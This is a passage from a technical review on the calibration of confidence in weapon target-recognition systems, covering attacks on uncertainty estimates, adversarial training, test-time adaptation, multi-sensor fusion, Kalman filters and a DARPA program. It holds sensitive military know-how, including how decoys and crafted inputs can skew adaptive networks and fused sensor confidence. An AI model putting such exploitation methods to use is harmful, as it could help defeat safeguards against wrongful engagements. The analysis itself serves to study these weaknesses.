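ECE is a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous for a weapon. The attack that lowered confidence produced an ECE of 0.540, but its main effect on a weapon would be to make it hold fire. The attack that raised confidence produced an ECE of only 0.124, but average confidence rose to 0.996. At least 96% of the images must then have passed a threshold of 0.9, and at least 8% of those were misclassified. However, starting from 0.9, raising confidence by ten points took about four times as many trial inputs as lowering it by ten points on this network, and 44 times as many on a newer design.

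Later work also found that attacks can make uncertainty estimates less reliable. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small changes to images made a Bayesian network much worse at using uncertainty to recognize unfamiliar inputs. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), an attack raised the ECE of a fake-image detector from 0.167 to as much as 0.251, and the detector became overconfident on the fakes it missed. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose actions after reading pages, some of which contained planted false evidence. In one test with planted evidence, average confidence was 76% but accuracy was 37%, and good calibration on clean pages did not carry over to the altered ones.

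### Evidential networks under attack

An evidential network can fail to report low evidence for a manipulated image. Kopetzki and colleagues altered small photographs until the predicted class changed, then used uncertainty to separate the altered images from the originals. The evidential network scored between 42 and 48 at every strength of attack, while guessing would score about 50. Certainty was as high as for the original, or higher, for some altered versions of a frog image that a network classified as a deer or a bird.

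Another attack targeted the uncertainty estimates directly, by changing unfamiliar pictures of house numbers to make them look familiar. The evidential network's score for separating these pictures from familiar photographs fell from 80 to 35. The other three methods scored between 19 and 24 after the attack.

*AEGIS* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing recent studies in which evidential learning improved the detection of adversarial examples. Differences in attack strength may explain part of the disagreement. Kopetzki and colleagues found that two of their four methods, though not the evidential network, detected a simpler attack better than the stronger one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods, many of which failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them. A good detection score therefore means little unless the test included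 an attack designed to defeat that detector.

### Defences and their limits

The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) argues that this should also hinder attacks that lower confidence, because they push an image towards the boundary between classes, which adversarial training makes harder to reach. The argument doesn't apply to attacks that push misclassified images further from the boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack, which lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones.

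Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead teach the network to be unsure about altered images, so that a threshold can reject them. For a change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the network's target is a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

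where $\epsilon$ is the largest change used in training. With ten classes, the target for the true class falls from 1 to 0.41 at a tenth of $\epsilon$ and to about 0.10 at half of it. The hope is that the network will stay unsure about larger changes and other kinds of change.

Stutz and colleagues set each threshold to reject at most 1% of correct answers on clean images. The table shows the error rate under attack among images that passed the threshold.

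| Images and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, as in training | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| House numbers, twice as strong | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| Small photographs, as in training | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Small photographs, twice as strong | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Small photographs, another kind of change | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

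The method was much better against the unfamiliar kind of change, and it rejected every image that started as random noise, while the ordinary network accepted 83% or more. But even its best result in the table would be unacceptable in a weapon. Allowing the threshold to reject up to 5% of correct answers helped only slightly. The measured error also depended on how many attempts the testers made, and an opponent may make more. On house numbers, the best single attack produced an error of 23.6%, while taking the worst result for each image over 84 attempts raised it to 39.1%.

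*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) notes that adversarial training calibrates the probability of the true class, while a deployed system can only read the probability of the predicted class. The two differ when the prediction is wrong, which is when the rejection threshold matters. For evidential networks, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that adversarial training could become ineffective, depending on how heavily evidence for wrong classes was penalized.

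Corrections after training did no better in Obadinma and colleagues' tests. With temperature scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 100-class network rose from 0.034 before the combined attack to 0.643 after it. A detector that was 98% accurate on ordinary adversarial examples was 50.5% accurate on images altered to raise confidence, no better than guessing. Compression scaling, the best defence in most of their tests, lowered the ECE to 0.218, but it works by raising low confidence scores, so it would weaken the safeguard on a weapon that holds fire when confidence is low.

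Rejecting more images also has a drawback. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier studies for assigning no penalty when a network rejects an altered image, even if the change is slight and the network could have classified the image correctly. An opponent could exploit a defence that rejects such images by making small changes to his real launchers.

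*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) offers a mathematical guarantee of how much harm a change to an image can do. It computes the worst Brier score, applied to the predicted class alone, that any change up to a fixed size could cause. If 95 of 100 answers are right, and a change could lower their confidence to 0.80 and raise confidence in the five wrong answers to 0.99, the worst score is 0.95 × 0.20² + 0.05 × 0.99² = 0.087. The guarantee covers only changes up to the chosen size, measured in pixel values. A camouflage net would usually exceed that size because it changes a large part of a vehicle's image.

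## Calibration of models that adapt in the field

The networks discussed so far stay fixed after testing while the conditions around them change. Test-time adaptation instead updates a deployed network on the unlabelled images it receives, to adjust it to a new season or sensor. This often makes the network more accurate but can make its confidence less reliable. The experiments in this section all use civilian images.

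### Recomputing the normalization statistics

The batch normalization layers in many image networks rescale each channel, meaning each feature that a layer computes, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the training images and stay fixed. The simplest form of adaptation recomputes them on each incoming batch of images and leaves the network's weights alone.

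Suppose a new sensor setting doubles every value in a channel. If a batch normalization layer still uses the mean and standard deviation from training, it passes on values unlike those the rest of the network was trained on. Recomputing these statistics on the new data doubles them too, which cancels out the change.

### Why lower entropy means higher confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further. After normalization, the network multiplies each channel by a scale and adds a shift. Tent recomputes the statistics and then adjusts these scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to lower the average entropy of its predictions:

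$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\log p_{ik}$$

Each adjustment takes effect from the next batch. Wang and colleagues chose to minimize entropy because predictions with lower entropy are more often right. But entropy is computed without labels, so the network can also lower it by becoming more confident in wrong answers.

A case with two classes and a single scale $\gamma$ shows this. If image $i$ has a logit gap of $t_i$, its probability for the first class is $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma t_i})$, and its entropy $H_i$ changes with the scale as follows:

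$$\frac{dH_i}{d\gamma} = -\gamma\, t_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i)$$

This is negative for every image with a non-zero gap, whatever the true class, so every such image increases $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ is the same as lowering the temperature, so the predicted classes stay the same and every confidence rises. When an engineer fits a temperature with labels, confident mistakes raise the loss and limit this effect, but entropy minimization works without labels and has no such limit.

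In this example, the network correctly classifies 73 of 100 images, each with a gap of 1 or −1. The table shows six adaptation steps with a step size of 1.

| | Before | After six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scale $\gamma$ | 1 | 2.28 |
| Confidence | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Correct answers | 73 | 73 |
| Average entropy | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Answers above a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | 100 |

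The network starts out calibrated and ends up overconfident by 18 points. A weapon with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would hold fire every time at first, but after six steps it would accept all 100 answers, including the 27 wrong ones.

Real networks have thousands of scales and shifts, and adjusting them can also change the class the network predicts for an image, which is how Tent improves accuracy. On small photographs in ten classes with the strongest corruption, Wang and colleagues report an error rate of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent. With 100 classes, the error rates were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Most of the gain came from recomputing the statistics, and minimizing entropy lowered the error rate by only another three to five points. On one difficult shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3%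 to 79.8%.

### Calibration before and after adaptation

Much recent work adapts vision-language models such as CLIP, which compare an image with short texts like "a photo of a tank" and choose the best match. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) creates altered views of an image and keeps those with the least uncertain predictions. It then adjusts the numbers that represent the text to lower the entropy of the average prediction, and resets them for each image.

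The effect in the two-class example also occurs in real models. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four adaptation methods on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Depending on the method, 61–90% of the images kept the same predicted class, so accuracy on them couldn't change. Average confidence on these images still rose by 9 to 30 percentage points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 9 to 20 points.

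*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods for CLIP. The table gives averages for some of these methods over ten sets of images, including cars, aircraft and satellite images.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8% | 5.7% |
| C-TPT, prompt tuning designed to preserve calibration | 57.4% | 6.6% |
| TDA, which stores earlier images for comparison | 58.1% | 9.2% |
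| TPT | 57.8% | 11.3% |
| TPS, which shifts the text representations | 56.9% | 21.2% |
| ECALP, which links images and texts in a graph | 59.4% | 32.2% |

ECALP, the most accurate method, was also the worst calibrated. Two in five of its answers were wrong, yet its average confidence was about 0.92, if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Adaptation also made confidence less useful for detecting unfamiliar classes. When Sheng and colleagues removed half the classes from the model's list, seven methods that adapt to one image at a time were all 0.6 to 4.1 points worse than unadapted CLIP at separating known from unknown classes.

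Tent has a similar effect on ordinary classifiers. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran it on small photographs with one type of noise. The calibration error tripled over the run, even though conditions never changed.

Earlier results were more favourable because they came from recomputing batch normalization statistics alone. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that recomputing these statistics improved accuracy and calibration on artificially corrupted images. Confidence fell slightly, and predictions made at a given confidence were more often correct. On small corrupted photographs, the Brier score of a ten-member ensemble with recomputed statistics hardly changed as the corruption grew stronger.

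Other shifts gave mixed results. On newly collected photographs of the same classes, recomputing the statistics lowered a single network's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% but improved its ECE from 0.085 to 0.065. For an ensemble, accuracy and ECE both got slightly worse. They also got worse on corrupted images for a network pre-trained on 300 million images, perhaps because its original statistics already reflected many such conditions. Recomputing the statistics therefore seems most useful when a shift mainly moves or rescales the network's internal values, as noise and blur do.

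### Variants that protect calibration

Several teams have changed prompt tuning so that it raises confidence less. *O-TPT* (Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues, 2025) pushes the text representations of different classes towards right angles. It reports better calibration than unadapted CLIP on specialized image sets, so adaptation doesn't have to harm calibration. *A-TPT* (2025) instead spreads out the angles between classes. Starting from prompts already tuned on labelled images, it reports an average ECE of 3.6%, compared with 7.9% for O-TPT and 18.4% for ordinary prompt tuning.

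Such constraints often reduce performance, according to *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026). That paper changes only where tuning starts and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) changes the loss so that the model can stay uncertain about an image when its average prediction across altered views of that image is uncertain.

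Most of these results are for classification and come from the methods' own inventors. A weapon would also need to detect objects and resist adversarial inputs, but *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), which adds temperature scaling to prompt tuning, lists both as still to be explored.

### Small batches, convoys and changing weather

Nado and colleagues found that a batch of 100 images was enough for good results. A missile approaching three vehicles doesn't have 100 different images, and 100 frames of the same vehicles are a poor substitute.

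A batch dominated by one class causes a different problem, because normalization moves that class's values toward zero. Suppose a channel has a value of about 3 for tanks and 1 for trucks, and the training images contain equal numbers of both. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1, so normalization gives tanks +1 and trucks −1. In a convoy of 90 tanks and ten trucks, the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation 0.6, so tanks get only +0.33. If the convoy contains only tanks, their average becomes zero, and about half of them get negative values, as trucks did in training.

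Minimizing entropy can make a network collapse into assigning every image to the same class with full confidence, since this brings entropy to zero. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a common safeguard that rewards the network for spreading its answers across classes over a batch. If a batch shows a convoy made up only of tanks, this safeguard would push the network to label some tanks as other classes.

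Collapse may take a long time to appear. *RDumb* (2023) found that every method it tested eventually did worse than an unadapted network in some settings. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) considers the standard benchmarks unsuitable for judging long-term stability. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that the results of adaptation depended crucially on the step size and the number of passes through the data. Designers of a weapon would have to choose both without labels from the field.

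A calibration correction that works in steady conditions can fail when conditions change rapidly. Nam and colleagues fitted a temperature before deployment and then adapted a 50-layer network with Tent. On small photographs in 100 classes, the ECE was 9.6% when the type of corruption stayed the same and 51.7% when it kept changing. Accuracy fell much less, from 52.7% to 45.7%. But with ten classes, the ECE was lower when the corruption kept changing (12.9%) than when it stayed the same (22.7%), so the effect on a given system is hard to predict.

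Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated in the changing 100-class stream, with an ECE of 11.1%. Nam and colleagues' own method reached 6.6%. It alters the brightness-like and contrast-like properties of an image's internal features 20 times and uses the share of unchanged predictions as the confidence. It then lowers that confidence if the prediction also stays the same when the content is scrambled, which is a sign of collapse.

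### Input from an opponent

An adaptive network learns from whatever its sensor records, and an opponent controls part of what is there to record. In the example with tanks and trucks, suppose a batch contains 45 of each and ten decoys with a channel value of 12. The decoys raise the mean from 2 to 3, so every real tank's value relative to the mean drops from +1 to 0, even though the tanks have not changed.

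Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into a stream of ordinary images. Five of eight adaptation methods lost more than one percentage point of average accuracy. The losses were largest on satellite images, where the simpler version of one method, DMN, fell from 35.8% to 14.8% while unadapted CLIP stayed at 23.1%. Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods stored the adversarial images in memory and compared later images with them.

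*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a few malicious inputs substantially degraded adaptation. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a less visible attack that causes errors only on inputs with a chosen trigger. These attacks, like those on fixed networks, alter digital images rather than real vehicles.

Some methods learn only from the network's confident predictions. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) cites evidence that learning from very uncertain images can hurt performance, so excluding them is a reasonable way to handle noise. But this offers little protection against a decoy that the network confidently mistakes for a launcher, because the network will still learn from that image.

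### Why the old threshold no longer fits

A confidence threshold chosen for the tested network is no longer right for the adapted one. In the two-class example, the threshold would have to rise from 0.9 to 0.993 after six steps to accept the same images as before. The system could calculate the new threshold only because adaptation changed just one scale. In a real network, adaptation changes some confidences more than others and also changes accuracy.

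Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, conclude that a fixed threshold is insufficient for monitoring an adapting network. They store 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions and use them to choose a new uncertainty threshold $\lambda_k$ after each update. With uncertainty $u$ equal to one minus confidence, they then estimate a lower limit for the average error rate up to step $t$:

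$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(u_k > \lambda_k) \;-\; P_0(u_0 > \lambda_0,\ \text{answer right})$$

The lower limit on the error rate in the field is the share of uncertain answers there minus the share of answers on the original images that were uncertain but right. If these shares are 34% and 4%, the error rate in the field is at least 30%. The monitor raises an alarm when this limit, with an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

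The alarm worked well in tests with four adaptation methods. It went off within 25 steps under the strongest noise and did not go off when there was no shift. It also detected a network that had collapsed to one class. But Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is harmful, and that the formula depends on an assumption that only labelled field data can verify.

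The formula also misses confident errors. If the network gives decoys the same high confidence as real launchers, neither the share of uncertain answers nor the estimated error rate rises. Testing on the stored images won't expose the problem, because they don't include the new decoys. Checking an adaptive weapon's error rate therefore still requires the true identities of some objects seen in the field.

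### Resets and frozen models

Designers can keep an adapting network from drifting indefinitely by resetting it. *RDumb* returns the network to its original state at regular intervals, which avoided collapse and matched or beat more elaborate methods. *RDumb++* (2026) instead resets the network when it detects drift, and tests this on streams of a million images.

Resets stop errors from building up but don't prevent the overconfidence that a single update can cause. Prompt tuning resets for every image, but its calibration error was still twice that of unadapted CLIP in Sheng and colleagues' comparison.

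A frozen copy of the original network can limit that effect. Jiang and colleagues run both versions on each image. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy than the frozen one, they raise its temperature until the two entropies match. In the two-class example, this brings the confidence back from 0.91 to 0.73. On CLIP's main version, the method had the lowest average ECE of the corrections they compared, across five adaptation methods and 15 data sets. But if the frozen network is already overconfident in snow, matching its entropy doesn't correct that.

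Designers can also stop adaptation after a short period. Nado and colleagues computed new statistics on one batch from each type of corruption, then froze them, and lost only a little of the improvement. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) trains a small correction module on 15 types of corruption before deployment and tests the frozen module on four others. An army could recompute the statistics once on arrival in a new theatre and freeze the network. It could then choose a threshold using labelled local images, and any rules on retesting changed weapon software could be applied to a fixed version. If the season or the enemy's equipment changed later, the army would have to repeat the process.

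## Miscalibrated confidence in multi-sensor fusion

Many weapons and vehicles carry several sensors so that one can make up for another's weakness. Fusion combines their outputs into one answer, and most fusion rules give more weight to a sensor that reports less uncertainty. An overconfident sensor therefore gets too much weight, and the fused answer can be more overconfident than any single sensor's output.

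### Multiplying the sensors' probabilities

Suppose a camera gives a probability $p_1$ for "tank" and a radar gives $p_2$, and tanks and trucks are equally common. If the two sensors' errors are independent for each class of vehicle, the fused odds are the product of the separate odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{tank})}{P(\text{truck})} = \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\times\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

When two sensors each report a confidence of 0.9, multiplying their odds gives 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a fused confidence of 0.988. A weapon with a firing threshold of 0.95 would therefore fire on the combined reading but not on either sensor alone.

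Now suppose that in the field each sensor is right only 70% of the time when it reports 0.9. The true odds are 7 to 3 for each, or 49 to 9 for both, so the fused confidence should be 0.845. The weapon's designers expected 1.2% of these answers to be wrong, but 15.5% are. If fog makes both sensors fail on the same vehicles, the second adds no information, so the right confidence is 0.7 and 30% of the answers are wrong.

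Dividing each sensor's logits by a temperature of 2.6 would correct the confidence if the errors were independent, but the fog case needs twice that temperature. Each sensor is right 70% of the time in both cases, so an engineer who tests the sensors separately can't tell which temperature to use. Choosing the right one requires recordings of the same vehicles by both sensors.

### Sensors that fail together

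Fog scatters both visible light and laser pulses, so a camera and a lidar tend to degrade together, while radar waves mostly pass through. An opponent may also deceive a camera, a radar and a thermal camera at once by using a decoy with the right shape, metal reflectors and a heater.

Even a rare shared failure can account for most of the errors. Suppose every sensor always reports a confidence of 0.9. In 90% of cases the air is clear, and each sensor is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. In the remaining 10%, fog makes all the sensors give the same answer, which is right half the time.

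| Sensors that agree | Fused confidence | Share of these answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.900 | 86.0% |
| Two | 0.988 | 93.0% |
| Three | 0.999 | 93.3% |

Adding a third sensor improves accuracy very little because fog causes 85% of the errors on which two sensors agree. However, it lowers the predicted error rate from 1.2% to 0.1%.

### What disagreement reveals

Comparing independent sensors can also expose overconfidence without labels. Two sensors that are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18% of vehicles. If each is right only 70% of the time, they disagree on 42%. Over 50 vehicles, an operator who assumed 90% accuracy would expect nine disagreements, but at 70% accuracy would see about 21, far too many to attribute to chance.

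A count for two sensors doesn't show which of them is at fault, but a third sensor can settle that. With two classes, independent errors and the same error rate for both classes, the share of vehicles $g_{ij}$ on which sensors $i$ and $j$ agree depends on their accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$:

$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

With three sensors, the disagreement rates between pairs are enough to solve for each sensor's accuracy if every sensor does better than guessing. If the camera and the radar disagree on 18% of vehicles, and a thermal camera disagrees with each of them on 34%, then the camera and the radar must each be right 90% of the time and the thermal camera 70%. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that even a noisier extra sensor can help detect faults, though it calls the effect modest.

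Checking whether sensors agree cannot detect failures they share. If fog causes two sensors to always make the same mistakes, they will agree as perfectly as two sensors that make none.

### Kalman filters

A weapon that follows a moving target needs its position as well as its class. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the position and a variance $P$ for its error. When a measurement $z$ arrives with a stated variance $R$, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

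$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K(z - \hat{x}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P$$

*Learning with Confidence* (2025) describes the gain $K$ as a measure of the filter's trust in the sensor. If a sensor's stated variance is too low, the gain is too high, and the filter follows the sensor's noise.

Suppose $P$ is 4 and a sensor states a variance of 1, when the true variance is 4. The gain is 0.8, and the filter claims an error variance of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The true error variance is

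$$(1-K)^2 \times 4 + K^2 \times 4 = 0.16 + 2.56 = 2.72$$

With the correct $R$, the gain would have been 0.5, and both the reported and the true variance would have been 2. The wrong value therefore makes the estimate less accurate but lowers its reported variance. If the units are metres, the filter reports a 95% chance that the target is within 1.75 metres of the estimate, but the true chance is 71%.

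The mistake also affects later measurements. If a measurement from an accurate radar with a variance of 1 arrives next, the filter gives it a gain of 0.44 instead of the optimal 0.73. A multi-target tracker uses the same variances to match detections to targets, so it may reject a correct detection as too far from an overconfident track.

The right variance depends on the conditions. *Machine Learning Aided GPS-Denied Navigation Using Uncertainty Estimation through Deep Neural Networks*, on military navigation, points out that cameras can't measure motion reliably in dark or featureless places. A network can estimate a new variance for every image. *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) trained one to output both an object's position and the covariance of its error, meaning the variances and how the errors in different directions vary together. The filter's estimates were much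 better with this covariance than with a fixed one. But the test used computer-rendered video, so it doesn't show whether the variance would rise in real fog.

### Consistency tests

Engineers call a filter consistent if its errors are as large as its variances imply. The usual test is the normalized estimation error squared (NEES), which for a state $x$ with $n$ quantities is

$$\text{NEES} = (x-\hat{x})^{\top} P^{-1} (x-\hat{x})$$

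A consistent filter has an average NEES of $n$. The example above has one quantity, so the average should be 1, but it is 2.72/0.8 = 3.4. If the errors are normally distributed, the average over 50 separate runs of a consistent filter lies between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of tests, so this filter would almost certainly fail.

A simpler check is to count how often the error stays within one, two or three estimated standard deviations. For the filter in the example, these shares are 41%, 72% and 90%, compared with 68%, 95% and 99.7% for a consistent filter. *Learned Uncertainty Calibration for Visual Inertial Localization* (2021) applies this check to systems that combine a camera with motion sensors. It reports that extended Kalman filters, which handle nonlinear problems, estimate position accurately in practice but underestimate their uncertainty.

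Both checks require the target's true position, which is available on a test range but seldom in combat. A filter in use can instead compare each measurement with its prediction and divide the squared gap by $P+R$. The average of this ratio should again be 1, and in the example it is (4+4)/(4+1) = 1.6. With one measurement from each of 50 tracks and the same limits, this test would detect the fault only about 69% of the time. It also misses an error that shifts every measurement equally, because the filter's predictions soon shift too.

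*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies a similar idea to aircraft. A network locates known points on a runway and estimates the uncertainty of each location, and the system rejects points that don't fit the rest. This works because the runway's layout is known in advance. A weapon rarely has such a reference for an enemy vehicle.

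### Covariance intersection

If two position estimates each have a variance of 1 and independent errors, their average has a variance of 0.5. If the errors are identical, averaging gains nothing and the variance stays at 1. Covariance intersection is a fusion rule for cases where nobody knows how far the errors are related. For two estimates with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, it computes

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{w}{P_1} + \frac{1-w}{P_2}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

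When both variances are 1, the result is 1 for every $w$. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses this case to show that the rule gives no gain in precision unless the correlation is known. The equivalent rule for class probabilities takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales it to sum to 1, so two reports of 0.9 combine to 0.9 instead of 0.988.

*State Estimation* (2026) criticizes covariance intersection as pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated and can't use any independent information they contain. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) describes a refinement, split covariance intersection, which divides each error into an independent part and a part whose correlation is unknown. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, with 0.6 independent and 0.4 of unknown correlation, the fused variance is 0.7. To use this version,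 engineers have to know how much of each sensor's error could come from a shared cause such as fog.

Covariance intersection does not protect against an overconfident sensor. Its guarantee that the fused variance is not understated holds only if each sensor's reported variance is at least as large as the true one, according to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023). If two sensors each report a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, covariance intersection gives a fused variance of 1. With equal weights, the true fused variance is 2 if the sensors' errors are independent and 4 if they are identical.

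### Combining evidence with Dempster's rule

The evidential networks described earlier split their output into beliefs $b_k$ in each class and an uncertainty $u$. Dempster's rule combines two such outputs. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives it as

$$b_k = \frac{b_k^1 b_k^2 + b_k^1 u^2 + b_k^2 u^1}{1-M}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1 u^2}{1-M}, \qquad M = \sum_{i \ne j} b_i^1 b_j^2$$

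where the raised numbers label the sensors and $M$ measures their conflict. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021) uses this rule to combine different "views" of an object, such as data from several sensors. When only one view is certain, the result depends on that view alone. That is a strength if the certainty is justified.

Suppose a camera in fog wrongly reports a belief of 0.95 in "tank" and an uncertainty of 0.05, while a radar reports a belief of 0.6 in "truck" and an uncertainty of 0.4. The fused beliefs are 0.88 for "tank" and 0.07 for "truck", with an uncertainty of 0.05. Dividing this uncertainty equally between the two classes gives "tank" a confidence of 0.907, which passes a threshold of 0.9. If the camera had reported a belief of 0.3 in "tank" and an uncertainty of 0.7, the fused answer would have been "truck", with a confidence of 0.68.

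*Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), which extends the method, claims that uncertainty increases when views conflict. In the example, conflict raises it from 0.020 to 0.047, still slightly below the camera's own 0.05. In general, the fused uncertainty can never exceed the lower of the two sensors' uncertainties, because $M$ is at most $(1-u^1)(1-u^2)$. A threshold on $u$ therefore can't stop an engagement that would have passed the same threshold on the more confident sensor alone.

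*Trusted Unified Feature-Neighborhood Dynamics for Multi-View Classification* (2024) later criticized the method on other grounds. It found that methods based on Dempster's rule performed inconsistently when views conflicted, and attributed this to the order in which the methods combine views. But the rule gives the same result in any order, so the inconsistency more likely came from differences in which views conflicted.

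*Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that separately trained networks don't share a scale for evidence. In a small experiment, changing only the depth of one network changed its evidence and uncertainty for the same input. A network that outputs more evidence only because of its design will dominate the fused answer without being more reliable.

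Their alternative trains a separate network, the router, that takes all the views as input and assigns a weight to the evidence from each. They report that this lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 8.27 percentage points on 14 data sets. Because the weights add up to one, the method averages evidence instead of accumulating it, which resembles covariance intersection. But the router learns its weights from training data, so it may not reduce the camera's weight in a kind of fog missing from that data.

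### Fusion inside one network

Many recent systems feed all the sensor data into one network and train it to give a single output, without specifying an uncertainty for each sensor. The network's weights determine how much it relies on each sensor, and they reflect how useful the sensors were in the training conditions.

*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested three multimodal classifiers by removing one type of input at a time. Confidence rose for a large share of test examples, and it could also rise when an input was corrupted. On one data set, 53% of the examples where confidence rose did so without the second input and the other 47% without the first, so reducing the weight of one sensor for every example wouldn't solve the problem.

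Ma and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever confidence rises after the removal of an input:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \text{conf(fewer inputs)} - \text{conf(more inputs)}\bigr)$$

Penalizing a network when its confidence rises after a sensor is removed reportedly improves calibration, accuracy and robustness. The penalty assumes that more information means less uncertainty, which is true only on average. Two independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18% of vehicles, and the right confidence in those cases is 0.5. Removing either sensor should raise it to 0.9. A perfect fusion system would therefore be penalized on those vehicles, and a network trained to avoid the penalty might stay confident when its sensors contradict each other. The experiments used general classification data, so they don't show how much a fogged camera would mislead a network that also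 uses lidar or radar.

### DARPA's Enabling Confidence program

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Enabling Confidence program in 2022 to make neural networks usable in statistical fusion. Existing methods could estimate the variances of a network's outputs but not their covariances, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts EC AIE opportunity*. Ignoring correlated errors in range and speed is the same kind of mistake as treating two fogged sensors as independent. In Defense One's *DARPA's '3rd Wave' AI Aims to Compute Uncertainty Along with Accuracy* (2022), program manager Bryan Jacobs gave the example of plotting an incoming fighter jet's path from several sensors or radars.

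The DARPA program gave projects nine months to show that accurate covariances were feasible and nine more to compute them ten times faster, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers interested in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. In the second phase, projects also had to show lower errors when using a network with a conventional estimator. DARPA limited each project to $1 million. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt computer science professor leads DARPA project to improve machine learning* (2022) announced an award of $875,000, and Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, announced another for detecting objects in images. Both announcements describe goals but give no results.

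In the slide presentation *Enabling Confidence in AI*, Jacobs calls the "probabilities" that networks produce "notional". He suggests that better uncertainty estimates could move human oversight of tactical defence systems "to a higher level". If that means people would review fewer individual decisions, an overconfident estimate would do more harm.

His slides show a radar tracker from the company STR. *Machine Learning Models for Improved Tracking from Range-Doppler Map Images* (Hou, Greenwood and Kumar, 2024) appears to describe the same work, since it comes from STR, had DARPA funding and uses the same design. One network detects moving vehicles in airborne radar images, a second estimates the covariance of the detection errors, and a conventional tracker combines the detections over time. With vehicles at constant speed, the average position error was 7 metres, compared with 114 metres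 for a standard detector with a covariance calculated from the radar's specifications. When the vehicles stopped, turned and changed speed, the errors were 10 and 140 metres respectively.

These are large improvements, but Hou and colleagues replaced the detector and the covariance at the same time, so the results don't show how much came from better uncertainty estimates. They also used one sensor and simulated images, generating the training images from eight real ones and the detector's test images from four others. They judged the tracker by the quality of its tracks and reported no consistency test.

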